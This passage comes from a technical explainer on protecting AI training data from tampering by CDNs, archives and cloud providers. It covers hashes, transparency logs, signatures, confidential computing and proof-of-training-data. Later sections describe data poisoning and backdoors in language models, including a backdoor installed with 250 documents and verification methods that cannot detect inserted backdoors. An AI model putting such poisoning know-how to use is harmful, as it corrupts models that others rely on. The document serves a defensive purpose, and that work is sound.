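*h*_CD = *H*(*h*_C ‖ *h*_D)

*r* = *H*(*h*_AB ‖ *h*_CD)

The symbol ‖ means that one hash directly follows the other. The final hash, *r*, is the root. If someone changes 1887 to 1878 on page A, *h*_A changes, and so do *h*_AB and *r*. Publishing *r* thus commits the archive to the exact content of all four pages.

The society can check that its page is in the dataset without downloading the other pages. It hashes its own page to get *h*_A and asks the archive for *h*_B and *h*_CD. From these it computes *h*_AB and then the root. If this root equals the published *r*, the dataset contains exactly the page that the society hashed. If the archive's copy has 1878, the roots won't match. But the check will also fail if the CDN added a harmless script before the crawler received the page.

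The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the number of pages. For *n* pages, it is about log₂ *n*, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains in a proposal for tracking the value of training data. For the 2.20 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl, the society would need at most 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes with SHA-256.

A Merkle tree can protect captions and labels as well as files. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes securing a training pipeline with a tree in which each item's hash covers its identifier, its label and the hashes of its files. Changing a single label therefore changes the root. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if the root doesn't match.

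A matching root still doesn't prove that a model was trained on that data, since a company could publish the root of one dataset and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* likewise notes that its method shows that records are intact but not that the training was done correctly. Proof-of-Learning is one attempt to close this gap. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats part of the training. However, *SciCheck* (2026) reports that later researchers found ways to fake a passing record for less than the cost of honest training.

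### Transparency logs

A root alone does not stop an archive from giving different users different data. The archive could give one laboratory a dataset with 1887 and another a dataset with 1878, each with its own correct root, and both laboratories' checks would succeed. They could discover the difference only if they knew that their roots should match.

A transparency log is a public list of such roots to which the operator can only add entries. Suppose an archive publishes one crawl a month, and the roots for the first four months are *r*₁ to *r*₄. The log is itself a Merkle tree, and its own root after two months is

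*s*₂ = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *r*₂).

After four months, it is

*s*₄ = *H*(*s*₂ ‖ *H*(*r*₃ ‖ *r*₄)).

Anyone who saved *s*₂ can ask for *H*(*r*₃ ‖ *r*₄) and check that hashing the two together produces *s*₄. If the operator has rewritten the entry for the first or second month, the result will be different. The check needs only one extra hash, so outsiders can monitor the log without storing the crawls.

Suppose the archive gives two laboratories different versions of the fourth crawl. If it logs only one root, the laboratory with the other version will find that its root is missing from the log. If it logs both, everyone can see two roots for the same crawl. The archive could instead show each laboratory a different log, but *s*₄ would then differ between them, and the laboratories, or independent monitors acting for them, would discover this when they compared the values.

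Carlini and colleagues propose this kind of transparency for web-scale datasets, modelled on the public logs of website certificates. For an index-type dataset, the log would cover the addresses, captions and hashes, so a compromised maintainer could not secretly give some users different captions. Archives could use the same approach for snapshots. The researchers also suggest it for download tools, because an attacker who tampered with one could make it skip the checks or insert other data.

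Software repositories already use such logs. PyPI publishes signed statements that a file with a particular hash came from a particular publisher, and links them to a transparency log. PyPI (2026) also warns users if a file was added more than 14 days after the first file in its release. A dataset log could support a similar warning if an archive added or replaced files long after publishing a crawl.

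NSA, CISA and partner agencies likewise recommend that organisations keep a signed, append-only record of changes to their data, so that no single party can manipulate it undetected. For this to work, someone outside the organisation must hold part of the record. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that a company can otherwise delete, edit or regenerate its logs after training without leaving evidence. The paper's system, FG-Trac, groups log entries into a Merkle tree and puts only the root on a blockchain. The entries stay in ordinary storage, so the blockchain holds little data.

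*SciCheck* asserts that no tool for checking the integrity of machine learning produces a record that outsiders can audit. FG-Trac appears to be a counterexample, since anyone with a log entry and the related hashes can check them against the blockchain. But FG-Trac is a research system, so it isn't evidence that the makers of large web datasets use such records.

*Poisoned Acoustics* suggests that developers could publish a root in a certificate log or in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, instead of on a blockchain. Common Crawl would first have to compute the tree, but would then need to publish only about 32 bytes a month. If several universities or libraries each kept a copy of the roots, an archive that wanted to conceal a change would have to alter every copy.

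## Could publishers sign content so that intermediaries cannot change it?

Publishers could do this for pages and files that are the same for every visitor, if they keep the signing key away from their CDN and the crawler knows to expect a signature. The technical standards exist, but publishers and crawlers have no common system for using them on ordinary web pages. In 2026, Cloudflare stopped supporting the scheme that came closest to providing one.

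Unlike an archive's hashes, a publisher's signature would also reveal a change that a CDN made before the archive received the page.

### Why a crawler can't prove what it received

Suppose the history society's CDN changes 1887 to 1878, and the society later complains to Common Crawl about the wrong date. Common Crawl can show its stored copy, but it can't prove that the CDN sent those bytes, even though the connection used TLS.

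This is because TLS protects a page with a key that both ends share. In simplified form, the sender uses the session key *k* to compute an authentication code for the content *m*,

*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*),

and the recipient computes the code again to check that *m* has not changed on the way. The code convinces the crawler, since only the CDN also knows *k*. It can't convince anyone else, because the crawler could have computed a valid code for any text it liked. The server does make a digital signature when the connection opens, but that signature covers the setup of the connection, not the page.

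With a digital signature on the page itself, the two sides would have different keys. The publisher would sign with a secret key, *sk*, and anyone could check the signature σ with the matching public key, *pk*:

σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) = valid or invalid

The crawler could store the publisher's signature with the page and show both to a developer years later as evidence that the page is unchanged, because the crawler can't make the signature itself. Since many CDNs hold their customers' TLS keys, the publisher would need a separate signing key.

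### Signing a web response

*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a way to sign requests and responses in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and crawlers use to request pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published the specification as RFC 9421.

The signer chooses which parts of a message to cover, because intermediaries may legitimately reorder or combine others. The signature can't cover the page's content directly. For that, the publisher also needs RFC 9530, in which Polli and Pardue, in *Digest Fields*, define headers that carry a hash of the content. The society could combine the two standards as follows:

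1. Its server hashes the page and puts the result, *d*, in a header named "Content-Digest".
2. It signs a list of the things it wants to protect, such as *d*, the page's address and the time of signing.
3. The crawler checks the signature with the society's public key.
4. The crawler hashes the page it received and compares the result with *d*.

If the crawler skipped the last step, a CDN could replace the page without changing the header or signature. Polli and Pardue note that a digest on its own mainly helps to catch accidental changes.

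The signature also needs to cover the page's address. If it covered only *d*, the CDN could answer a request for the page about the bridge with a validly signed page about the town hall. The scheme by Backman and colleagues lets the signer of a response include parts of the request, such as the address, in the signature and set an expiry time.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the right party made it, because an attacker can attach one made with a different key. Each application of the standard must therefore specify which parts of a message signers have to cover and how to find the right key. Publishers and crawlers would have to agree on these rules before a general-purpose crawler could rely on the standard.

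Browser makers have worked out such rules for scripts. WICG, a group that develops new web features, proposes in *Signature-based Integrity* that a website specify the public key it expects for a script and that the browser check the script's signature against that key before running it. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* scheduled the feature for version 141.

This would have suited the Polyfill library, because one key could have signed every version of its script. It would have stopped the domain's new owner only if the original developers had kept the key when they sold the domain.

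### Signed Exchanges

Signed Exchanges applied the same idea to whole pages. *Signed HTTP Exchanges* (Yasskin, 2020) describes a file that contains a page's address, headers and content, with a signature that protects all three. The browser checks the signature against a certificate for the publisher's domain, so any server can deliver the file. The certificate needs a special extension, and browsers must reject certificates with that extension for ordinary TLS connections, which discourages publishers from using one key for both purposes.

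A crawler could have used this format to check pages, but in practice it mainly made pages load faster. Cloudflare explained that Google Search would store signed pages and sometimes load them before a user clicked on a result. Google could deliver these pages but not alter them, because it didn't have the signing key.

However, according to Cloudflare's *Enable Automatic Signed Exchange*, site owners who wanted the feature had to let Cloudflare manage their certificates. Cloudflare could therefore have changed 1887 to 1878 on a page and signed the altered version.

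The format never became a standard. Yasskin last revised the draft in July 2020, and it expired six months later. *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)*, Can I use's browser support table with data from 2024, lists Chrome, Edge and Opera as supporting it, but not Safari or Firefox. After disabling the feature in October 2025, Cloudflare (2026) announced the end of its support in June.

Signed Exchanges would also have needed changes to be useful for training data. A signature is valid for at most seven days, according to Chrome for Developers' *Signed HTTP Exchanges*, but a crawl may sit in an archive for years before a developer uses it. An expired signature still shows that someone with the key signed the page, but a person who stole the key later could sign a false page and backdate it. To rule this out, the developer would need independent evidence of when the archive received the page, such as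 a transparency log entry.

### Photographs and archives

Signatures are more common on media files than on web pages. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, maintains a standard for "content credentials". These are signed records that a camera, an editing program or a publisher attaches to a photograph, video or document. Each record includes a hash of the content and can describe how someone made or edited it. Anyone with the file can check the record, then decide whether to trust the signer.

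Because the record is usually stored inside the file, it can pass through a CDN, a crawler and an archive. But if a CDN resizes a photograph, the hash no longer matches. Software that supports the standard can add a new signed record of the change, but a verifier who has only the smaller picture must trust the CDN's account of the change. Anyone can also strip the record out. A developer who collects images with img2dataset would have to check each file's record before the tool resizes and re-encodes the image.

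Archives can also sign what they collect. Webrecorder, a project that develops archiving software, has published a method for signing WACZ files, which package WARC files with an index. The organisation that made the archive signs a list of the files' hashes, and can add its domain certificate and an independent timestamp. Anyone can then check who captured the pages and whether anyone has changed them since.

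If Common Crawl signed its digests with a key that Amazon didn't have, Amazon could no longer change a stored page and replace its digest unnoticed. But like a hash, the signature would show only that the page matched what the archive had received.

### Web Bot Auth

Some of the newest work on web signatures concerns the crawler's request, not the publisher's page. In October 2025, the IETF set up a working group to let bots prove their identity to websites. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, includes crawlers for AI training and web archives in its scope.

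Sites currently recognise crawlers by the name they give, which anyone can copy, or by IP address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that a crawler's operator publish its public keys at a web address. The crawler signs each request and includes that address, and the site fetches the keys and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the sender holds the private key matching one of the published keys, but not that the operator is honest.

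It also doesn't protect the page that the crawler gets back. The underlying standard lets servers sign responses, and Meunier and Major recommend this for the response that contains the list of keys. The server signs a hash of the list with each key, so nobody can present a copied list as their own. They propose nothing similar for the pages that crawlers collect.

Reliable identification also makes it easier for a site to treat a crawler differently from other visitors. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among the uses of their proposal, and the charter mentions sites that want to offer automated visitors a different level of service. There are good reasons to do this. For example, a newspaper could give full articles to an AI company that has paid for them, without worrying that an impostor would get them too.

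But a hostile CDN would benefit as well. The proposal allows a proxy in front of the site to check the signatures, so the CDN could know which company's crawler sent a request and alter only the pages it returned to that crawler. The added risk is probably modest, because major crawlers already identify themselves. A crawler's operator could still compare the pages returned for signed and unsigned requests, unless sites began to block unsigned crawlers.

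*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to separate wanted from unwanted bots without linking a request to a specific sender. A CDN could not then use the credential to single out one company's crawler, although the crawler's IP address might still reveal which company runs it.

Neither proposal is a standard yet. The working group had planned to submit its authentication method for approval by April 2026, but the IETF (2026) still had both drafts on the agenda for a July meeting, and Meunier and Major published another revision in August.

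### Notarised connections

A crawler could also obtain evidence without any help from the publisher, by having a third party witness the connection. TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a protocol that researchers at Cornell University developed, both do this by preventing the crawler from knowing the whole session key until it's too late to forge anything. In outline, a notarised connection works like this:

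1. The crawler and a notary each hold a share of the session key. Together they carry out the calculations that a browser would normally do alone, without revealing their shares to each other. To the website, this looks like an ordinary TLS connection.
2. The crawler receives the encrypted page and commits to it, which means that it can't later substitute another.
3. The notary releases its share, and the crawler can now check and read the page.
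4. The notary signs a statement that lets the crawler prove to others what the server sent.

The crawler could not have forged the server's authentication code, because it didn't know the full key when it committed to the data. Other people still have to trust that the notary didn't conspire with the crawler. In DECO, the party that wants the proof takes part in the connection, so it doesn't need to trust a separate notary. The crawler can also prove a single fact about a page, such as the year shown on it, without revealing the rest.

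These joint calculations take far more computing and network traffic than an ordinary request, so notarising billions of pages is impractical, though a crawler could notarise a small sample. The notary also has to take part while the connection is open, so nobody can notarise a page that is already in an archive.

If a CDN terminates the TLS connection, the notary can certify only what the CDN sent. In the society's dispute with Common Crawl, a notarised record would show that a server with a valid certificate for the society's domain had sent 1878. That would clear Common Crawl, but it would not show whether the CDN, the hosting company or the society had introduced the error.

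The table compares what the techniques would reveal if the developer had the necessary records and checked them.

| Technique | Change by a CDN before the crawl | Change by an archive after the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Digest without a signature | No, because the CDN can replace the digest | Only if someone else has kept the digest |
| Publisher's signature with a key the CDN lacks | Yes | Yes |
| Signature with a key the CDN manages | No | Yes |
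| Archive's signature | No | Only if someone else has kept the original signature |
| Web Bot Auth | No | No |
| Notarised connection | No | Yes |

### Pages that change for good reasons

A signature fails after any change to the content it covers, including a change the publisher wanted. Backman and colleagues point out that an intermediary that changes a page's encoding, for example by compressing it, also changes its Content-Digest, which invalidates the signature. Pardue and West (2026), in *HTTP Unencoded Digest*, propose a digest of the content before compression, which would solve that problem. Their draft was with the IETF's editors in June.

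It would not help if the CDN inserted a script or, as Cloudflare does at an AI agent's request, replaced the HTML with Markdown. The CDN could sign the new version, but the crawler would have to trust the CDN that the text was faithful to the original. To check the publisher's signature, the crawler would also need the original page. Publishers could avoid some of these failures by signing an article's text separately from the page around it, so that a new menu or advertisement would not invalidate the signature. They would first have to agree with crawler operators on exactly where the article began and ended.

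Pages that a server assembles for each visitor are harder to sign because the server must sign them as it sends them, so the key has to be on a machine that is always online. Signing personalised content also creates a privacy risk, and Cloudflare's *Signed exchanges caveats* warns against packaging it because other people may receive the same signed file. Yasskin advises publishers to choose particular public pages to sign instead of signing everything by default. These problems matter less for training data than for browsing, because bulk crawlers mostly collect pages that anyone can see without logging in.

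### Who holds the key?

Yasskin defines a publisher as whoever controls a site's server, as distinct from the author who wrote the content. For a small site, this could defeat the purpose of signing, because if the history society's hosting company signed every page automatically, it could also sign one with the wrong year. The society could sign pages on its own computer before uploading them, but few small organisations have the staff to manage keys safely for years.

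A stolen signing key can do more damage than a stolen TLS key. To misuse a TLS key, an attacker normally has to redirect visitors to a false server, which the owner may notice. A page signed with a stolen signing key is valid wherever it comes from, so the owner can't detect misuse by watching the domain's DNS records or traffic.

Certificates can also end up with the wrong party. For Signed Exchanges, Yasskin estimated that recovery would take about 16 days: one for a public log to show the false certificate, five for the authority to revoke it, and ten for the last proof of its validity to expire. The estimate assumes that the domain's owner is watching the log and reports the certificate at once.

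A CDN might not need to steal a key, because it could get a certificate for a signing key of its own. Certification authorities issue certificates to parties that can show control of a domain, which a company that serves the site or runs its DNS records can often do. Crawlers could guard against a substituted key by remembering each site's key and investigating any change. The society could also publish its key somewhere the CDN doesn't control, such as a register run by a library.

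### The unsigned majority

Most web pages have no signature, so a crawler that discarded every unsigned page would collect very little. But if the crawler accepts unsigned pages, a CDN can remove the society's signature, change the year and deliver a page that looks like any other unsigned page. The crawler could detect this only if it knew, from a source other than the CDN, that the society signs all its pages.

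People may also respond to strict checking by turning it off. Backman and colleagues warn that this may happen when signatures keep failing and people want their systems to work again. A crawler's operator might do the same after losing thousands of good pages because a CDN had started inserting a script.

Developers could give signed pages more weight instead of excluding unsigned ones, but this could bias the corpus towards large organisations with technical staff. Publishers would bear most of the cost of signing, while AI companies would get much of the benefit. Publishers who don't want their pages in training data would have little reason to sign them.

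Signing is much easier for sources that already publish their content as large files, such as Wikipedia's snapshots or a government's statistics. The publisher can use one signature to cover a list of hashes for the whole release. It can create the signature offline, and developers know where to look for it. Signing these releases would protect only a small part of the training data, but that part would include sources that developers particularly want to be accurate.

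### Origin and truth

A signature shows where content came from, not whether it is true. The society's signature on the page would be valid even if the society itself mistakenly believed that the bridge opened in 1878, or if a visitor had given the wrong year in a comment and the society's server had signed the whole page. Someone who bought the society's lapsed domain could get a new certificate and sign whatever they liked, though a crawler that had stored the old key would detect the change.

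A dishonest publisher could sign one version of a page for crawlers and another for people. Both signatures would be valid, so checking one version alone would not reveal that the other existed. But anyone who obtained both could prove that the same key had signed them, so the publisher could not easily blame its CDN.

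## How can a developer protect data held on rented storage and computers?

A page that reaches the developer with a valid signature can still change afterwards in storage rented from a cloud company. Unlike at earlier stages of the route, the developer can hash the data before handing it over and check the hash again before training. This check gives less protection if the developer also collects and filters its data on rented machines, because the cloud company has then held the data from the start.

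### Checksums that the provider computes

Cloud storage services already check files for damage. AWS's *Introducing default data integrity protections for new objects in Amazon S3* (2024) describes how Amazon's storage service does this:

1. The customer's upload software computes a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, and sends it with the file.
2. S3 computes its own checksum from what it received and compares the two.
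3. If they match, S3 stores the file and keeps the checksum in the file's metadata.
4. S3 rechecks stored files periodically, and the customer can request the checksum at any time to compare it with a local copy.

These steps catch faulty network hardware, failing disks and software bugs. They don't protect the customer from Amazon, or from an intruder who controls its storage system, because either could replace the checksum along with the file.

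Keeping a separate copy of the checksum would not fully solve this. By default, S3 uses cyclic redundancy checks, which are meant to catch accidental changes. Unlike a cryptographic hash, they do not stop someone from deliberately making a different file with the same checksum.

### A signed list that the developer controls

A developer can compute a cryptographic hash of every file before uploading it, and sign the list of hashes with a key that it keeps away from the cloud company. The training program then checks each file against the list when loading it. The company can safely store the list, because it can't sign an altered one. But it could return an old dataset with the old signed list, so the developer also needs its own record of which version is current.

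A signed list reveals damage but can't repair it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping copies of training data in several locations and periodically rehashing them. Ideally, different companies would hold the copies.

Hashing everything during loading can slow training down, which tempts developers to skip it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, moved the work to the graphics processors (GPUs) that train the model. They also had to deal with shuffling, since training programs load documents in random order and mix data from different suppliers. An ordinary hash of a whole dataset depends on the order of its contents, so they used a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the individual items:

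*D* = *h*(*M*₁) + *h*(*M*₂) + … + *h*(*M*ₖ) mod *q*

*M*₁ to *M*ₖ are the items, *h* is a hash function, and "mod *q*" keeps the total within a fixed size. The order of the items doesn't affect the total. Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it with the total the supplier signed. A supplier that removes a document can subtract that document's hash instead of rehashing the whole dataset.

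The drawback is that the total is complete only when every item has loaded. Developers often train a large language model on most of its documents only once, so training could be nearly over before the check failed. Dividing the dataset into smaller signed parts would reveal a change sooner.

Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the machine running the check is secure. That assumption is reasonable if an attacker has altered only the stored files. But if the same company provides the storage and the training machines, it might be able to change a file and disable the check.

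### Signed records of each processing step

Filtering changes a dataset's hash just as tampering does. To tell the two apart, the developer needs a record of what each step did.

Software companies face the same problem when they turn source code into a finished program, and many of their tools would also work for data. One is in-toto, an open-source framework in which each step produces a signed record. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), this lets a user check that the expected steps produced the file they received. SLSA, a set of security levels for building software, uses in-toto's format to record how a program was built.

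A developer might extract text from raw pages and then filter it. The extraction record lists hash *a* for the pages and hash *b* for the extracted text. The filtering record lists hash *b* for that text and hash *c* for the resulting training set. Each record also identifies the program used.

If the storage company changes 1887 to 1878 between the two steps, the filter receives text whose hash is not *b*, and no signed record shows the change. The filter's record does show its own changes, such as deleting half the pages, so the developer can see why *c* differs from *b*.

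Sigstore, another open-source project, makes such records easier to sign. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how signers log in with an existing account, receive a short-lived certificate and sign the file. Sigstore then enters the signature in a transparency log. Signers have to protect their accounts instead of guarding a key for years. The log shows who signed a file but not who distributed it, so the file has the same signature wherever someone uploads it. This is enough to check integrity, because an altered copy would fail the check no matter who supplied it.

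A signed record is unreliable if an intruder controls the machine that produced it, because the intruder could run a different filter and sign a false record. The developer could detect this by repeating the step on another machine and comparing the outputs, as long as the program always produces the same output from the same input. Repeating every step would double the amount of processing, but the developer could repeat only a random sample of them.

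### What protected hardware can vouch for

Confidential computing makes it harder to interfere with a program while it runs. It relies on trusted execution environments, such as the confidential virtual machines that shield their memory from the cloud company. The developer can check such a machine from a distance through remote attestation:

1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads.
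2. The hardware signs these hashes with a key that the cloud company should not be able to extract.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
4. If they match, the developer sends the key that decrypts the dataset.

The hardware thus verifies which software started and that it is isolated from the rest of the machine, but it doesn't verify the data. The expected software may also have bugs. Encrypting stored data adds some protection, because a company that can't read the files can't find the history society's page to change the year.

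*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines attestation with signed processing records. Its threat model explicitly includes a cloud provider that poisons training data while preparing it. Software in the protected environment hashes everything that enters or leaves a step and signs a record with a key generated inside that environment. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links the steps into a chain, and a transparency log stores the records. An intruder would have to defeat the protected environment as well as the ordinary operating system to sign a false record.

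The developer still has to trust several parties. Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel, assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and that the people who run the log and check the records are honest. Their prototype uses Intel's protected environment, so its users would rely on Intel instead of the cloud company.

They also leave out two well-studied kinds of attack. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. If one exposed the hardware's signing key, an attacker could produce valid attestations for a machine with no protection. Physical attacks require access to the machine, which is hard for a remote intruder to get, but a cloud company keeps the machines in its own buildings. Confidential computing is therefore a more convincing defense against intruders and individual employees than against the cloud company itself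 or a government that can force it to cooperate.

The prototype also protects only ordinary processors, while developers train large models on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues describe GPU attestation as a remaining difficulty. According to Gan and Ghodsi, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs now support confidential computing.

### Proving which data a model learned from

Intact files and correct processing records don't show that the training run used those files. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed an early way to check, called proof-of-training-data. The method was meant for auditors who suspect a developer of lying, but a developer that pays another company to train its model could use it to check that company.

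The trainer gives the verifier the dataset, the training settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier can then use three methods:

- **Retraining.** As in Proof-of-Learning, the verifier repeats the training between some checkpoints and compares the results. Small differences are normal, because hardware introduces some randomness.
- **Memorisation.** A model briefly becomes better at predicting text it has just seen. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier computes *M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on *d*), where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. This value should be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*.
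- **A fixed order.** The trainer must derive the model's starting values and the order of the documents from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character would produce a completely different order, so the trainer can't easily invent another dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues tested these methods mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Checking memorisation on 1% of the documents, along with their order, took 1.3% of the computing power used for training. Retraining any segments would take additional computing power.

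The memorisation test can't find data that the trainer has secretly added, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Retraining can find it, but only if the verifier picks the right segment and the addition is large enough to notice. The smallest addition tested was 5% of a segment of about 490 million tokens. Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor with 250 documents, which would have made up less than 0.1% of such a segment. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and the verifier has to see the training data and the model's parameters.

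Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address some of these problems. Their software runs alongside the training program. It records a hash of each batch of data and a compact fingerprint of the model before and after each update, then repeats a random sample of the updates to see whether the declared data produces the recorded result. If it repeats 1% of them, and every repeat of a false update exposes it, the probability of catching at least one of *k* false updates is

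1 − 0.99^*k*.

The probability of detection is about 63% for 100 false updates and 95% for 300. In experiments that spread the changes evenly through training, the system almost always detected added, removed and swapped data at the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. The probability would be lower if fewer updates were affected, but a verifier could compensate by repeating more of the training updates.

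Liu and Sharma's system depends on a small recording program, which they protect by making its code hard to understand. They assume that nobody can forge or alter this program, and that an attacker controls only what an ordinary user of the machine can. A cloud company also controls the hardware and system software, so their method is better suited to checking a developer that rents machines than to checking the company that owns them.

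Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the machine, because they prove mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about the data or the model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to a dataset and a finished model, then proves that the model was trained on that dataset. An auditor can later ask for further proofs about the data. The developer would still have to compare the committed dataset with its own hashes, since a proof about an altered dataset would be just as valid.

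In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proofs of a full training run "prohibitively expensive" for models built like today's language models. They instead prove only how well a fixed model predicts texts that an auditor chooses afterwards. This can confirm a claim about the model's performance, but it doesn't show which data the model learned from. *ZKPROV* (2025) focuses on the dataset but does not try to verify how the model was trained.

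Developers can't skip protecting the data and instead test the finished model for traces of a document. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that such tests can't reliably determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

### What the checks cost

The reported costs are modest, except for zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs, but they come from small experiments.

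| Source | What the system checks | Scale of the test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Ghodsi | Signed datasets during loading | 50,000 images and about 40,000 texts | 13% of data-processing time for images and 5% for texts |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Processing steps in protected hardware | Further training of two small models | Less than 8% extra training time |
| Liu and Sharma | The data behind each update | A model with 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
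| Liang and colleagues | A model's score on chosen texts | Models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds to prove the operations covered |

Gan and Ghodsi's percentages are for small batches. The same check on ordinary processors took 41% of the time for images and 76% for texts, which is why they moved it to GPUs. Liu and Sharma measured their 19% on a model split across two GPUs, where their software could do much of its work while the GPUs were exchanging data. None of these tests resembles a commercial training run on thousands of GPUs, where the percentages could be quite different.

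The cheapest first step is to keep a signed list of the data's hashes. This needs no special hardware and lets the developer detect changes to stored data, as long as the machine that checks the hashes has not been compromised.

### Official guidance

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance that US and allied security agencies issued in May, recommends several of these measures. It advises organisations to sign their original data and to have anyone who changes it sign the new version. Before each training run, organisations should also verify the append-only database that holds their data. If the check fails, they should abort the run and look for changes. The guidance also recommends processing data in secure enclaves, a form of trusted execution environment.

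The guidance also covers the poisoning of web-scale datasets, drawing on Carlini and colleagues' work on lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots. The agencies are most worried about crawled web pages, which have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to alter many sites. They advise organisations that can't examine web-crawled data properly not to use it until there is better infrastructure for establishing trust.

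Accepting only facts that appear on many websites works less well against infrastructure operators than against outsiders. One CDN may serve hundreds of the sites that agree, so a developer would have to count operators as well as websites. The rule would also exclude facts that only one site reports, such as the opening date of a small town's bridge.

Another of the agencies' recommendations, adding clean data to outnumber a small quantity of poisoned examples, looks weaker now than it did in May 2025. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that doubling the training data made little difference to their backdoor.

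Banerjee and Aarne aim their proposals more directly at the developers of the most advanced models. They recommend keeping data in storage that can be written once and never changed, and logging every filter and transformation. Developers should record the address and time of collection for web data, and which model wrote any AI-generated text, because a compromised model could pass on unwanted behaviour through its output. They should also plant known bad samples to test whether their filters still catch them. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filters.

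A record of the model's state and data at every training step would also be useful, but it would probably require too much storage with current methods.

### Binding rules and adoption

Neither the joint guidance nor Banerjee and Aarne's proposals are binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that organisations are "encouraged" to review the guidance. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as government agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure, though parts of it address those who build large models.

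Banerjee and Aarne want NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary standards that government buyers could use as benchmarks. The only obligation they suggest is that developers with large federal contracts might eventually have to join government-led security exercises. Meanwhile, a developer can bind its cloud company to some protections by writing them into the contract.

Adoption is easiest to see for finished models. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), NVIDIA uses an open standard to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The signatures let users check that they have received the model NVIDIA released, but don't show whether its training data was intact. Spoczynski and colleagues reported in 2025 that some developers were beginning to use SLSA when fine-tuning models.

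There is much less public evidence about training data. Gan and Ghodsi wrote in 2025 that existing machine learning systems lacked any check of authenticity, which is a slight overstatement because the download tool img2dataset offers an optional hash check. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of the measures they recommend slow developers down, which prevents companies from adopting them. Little is publicly known about whether the leading AI companies check signed hashes of their training data before each run. Some may do so without announcing it, because describing a defence in detail can help an attacker.
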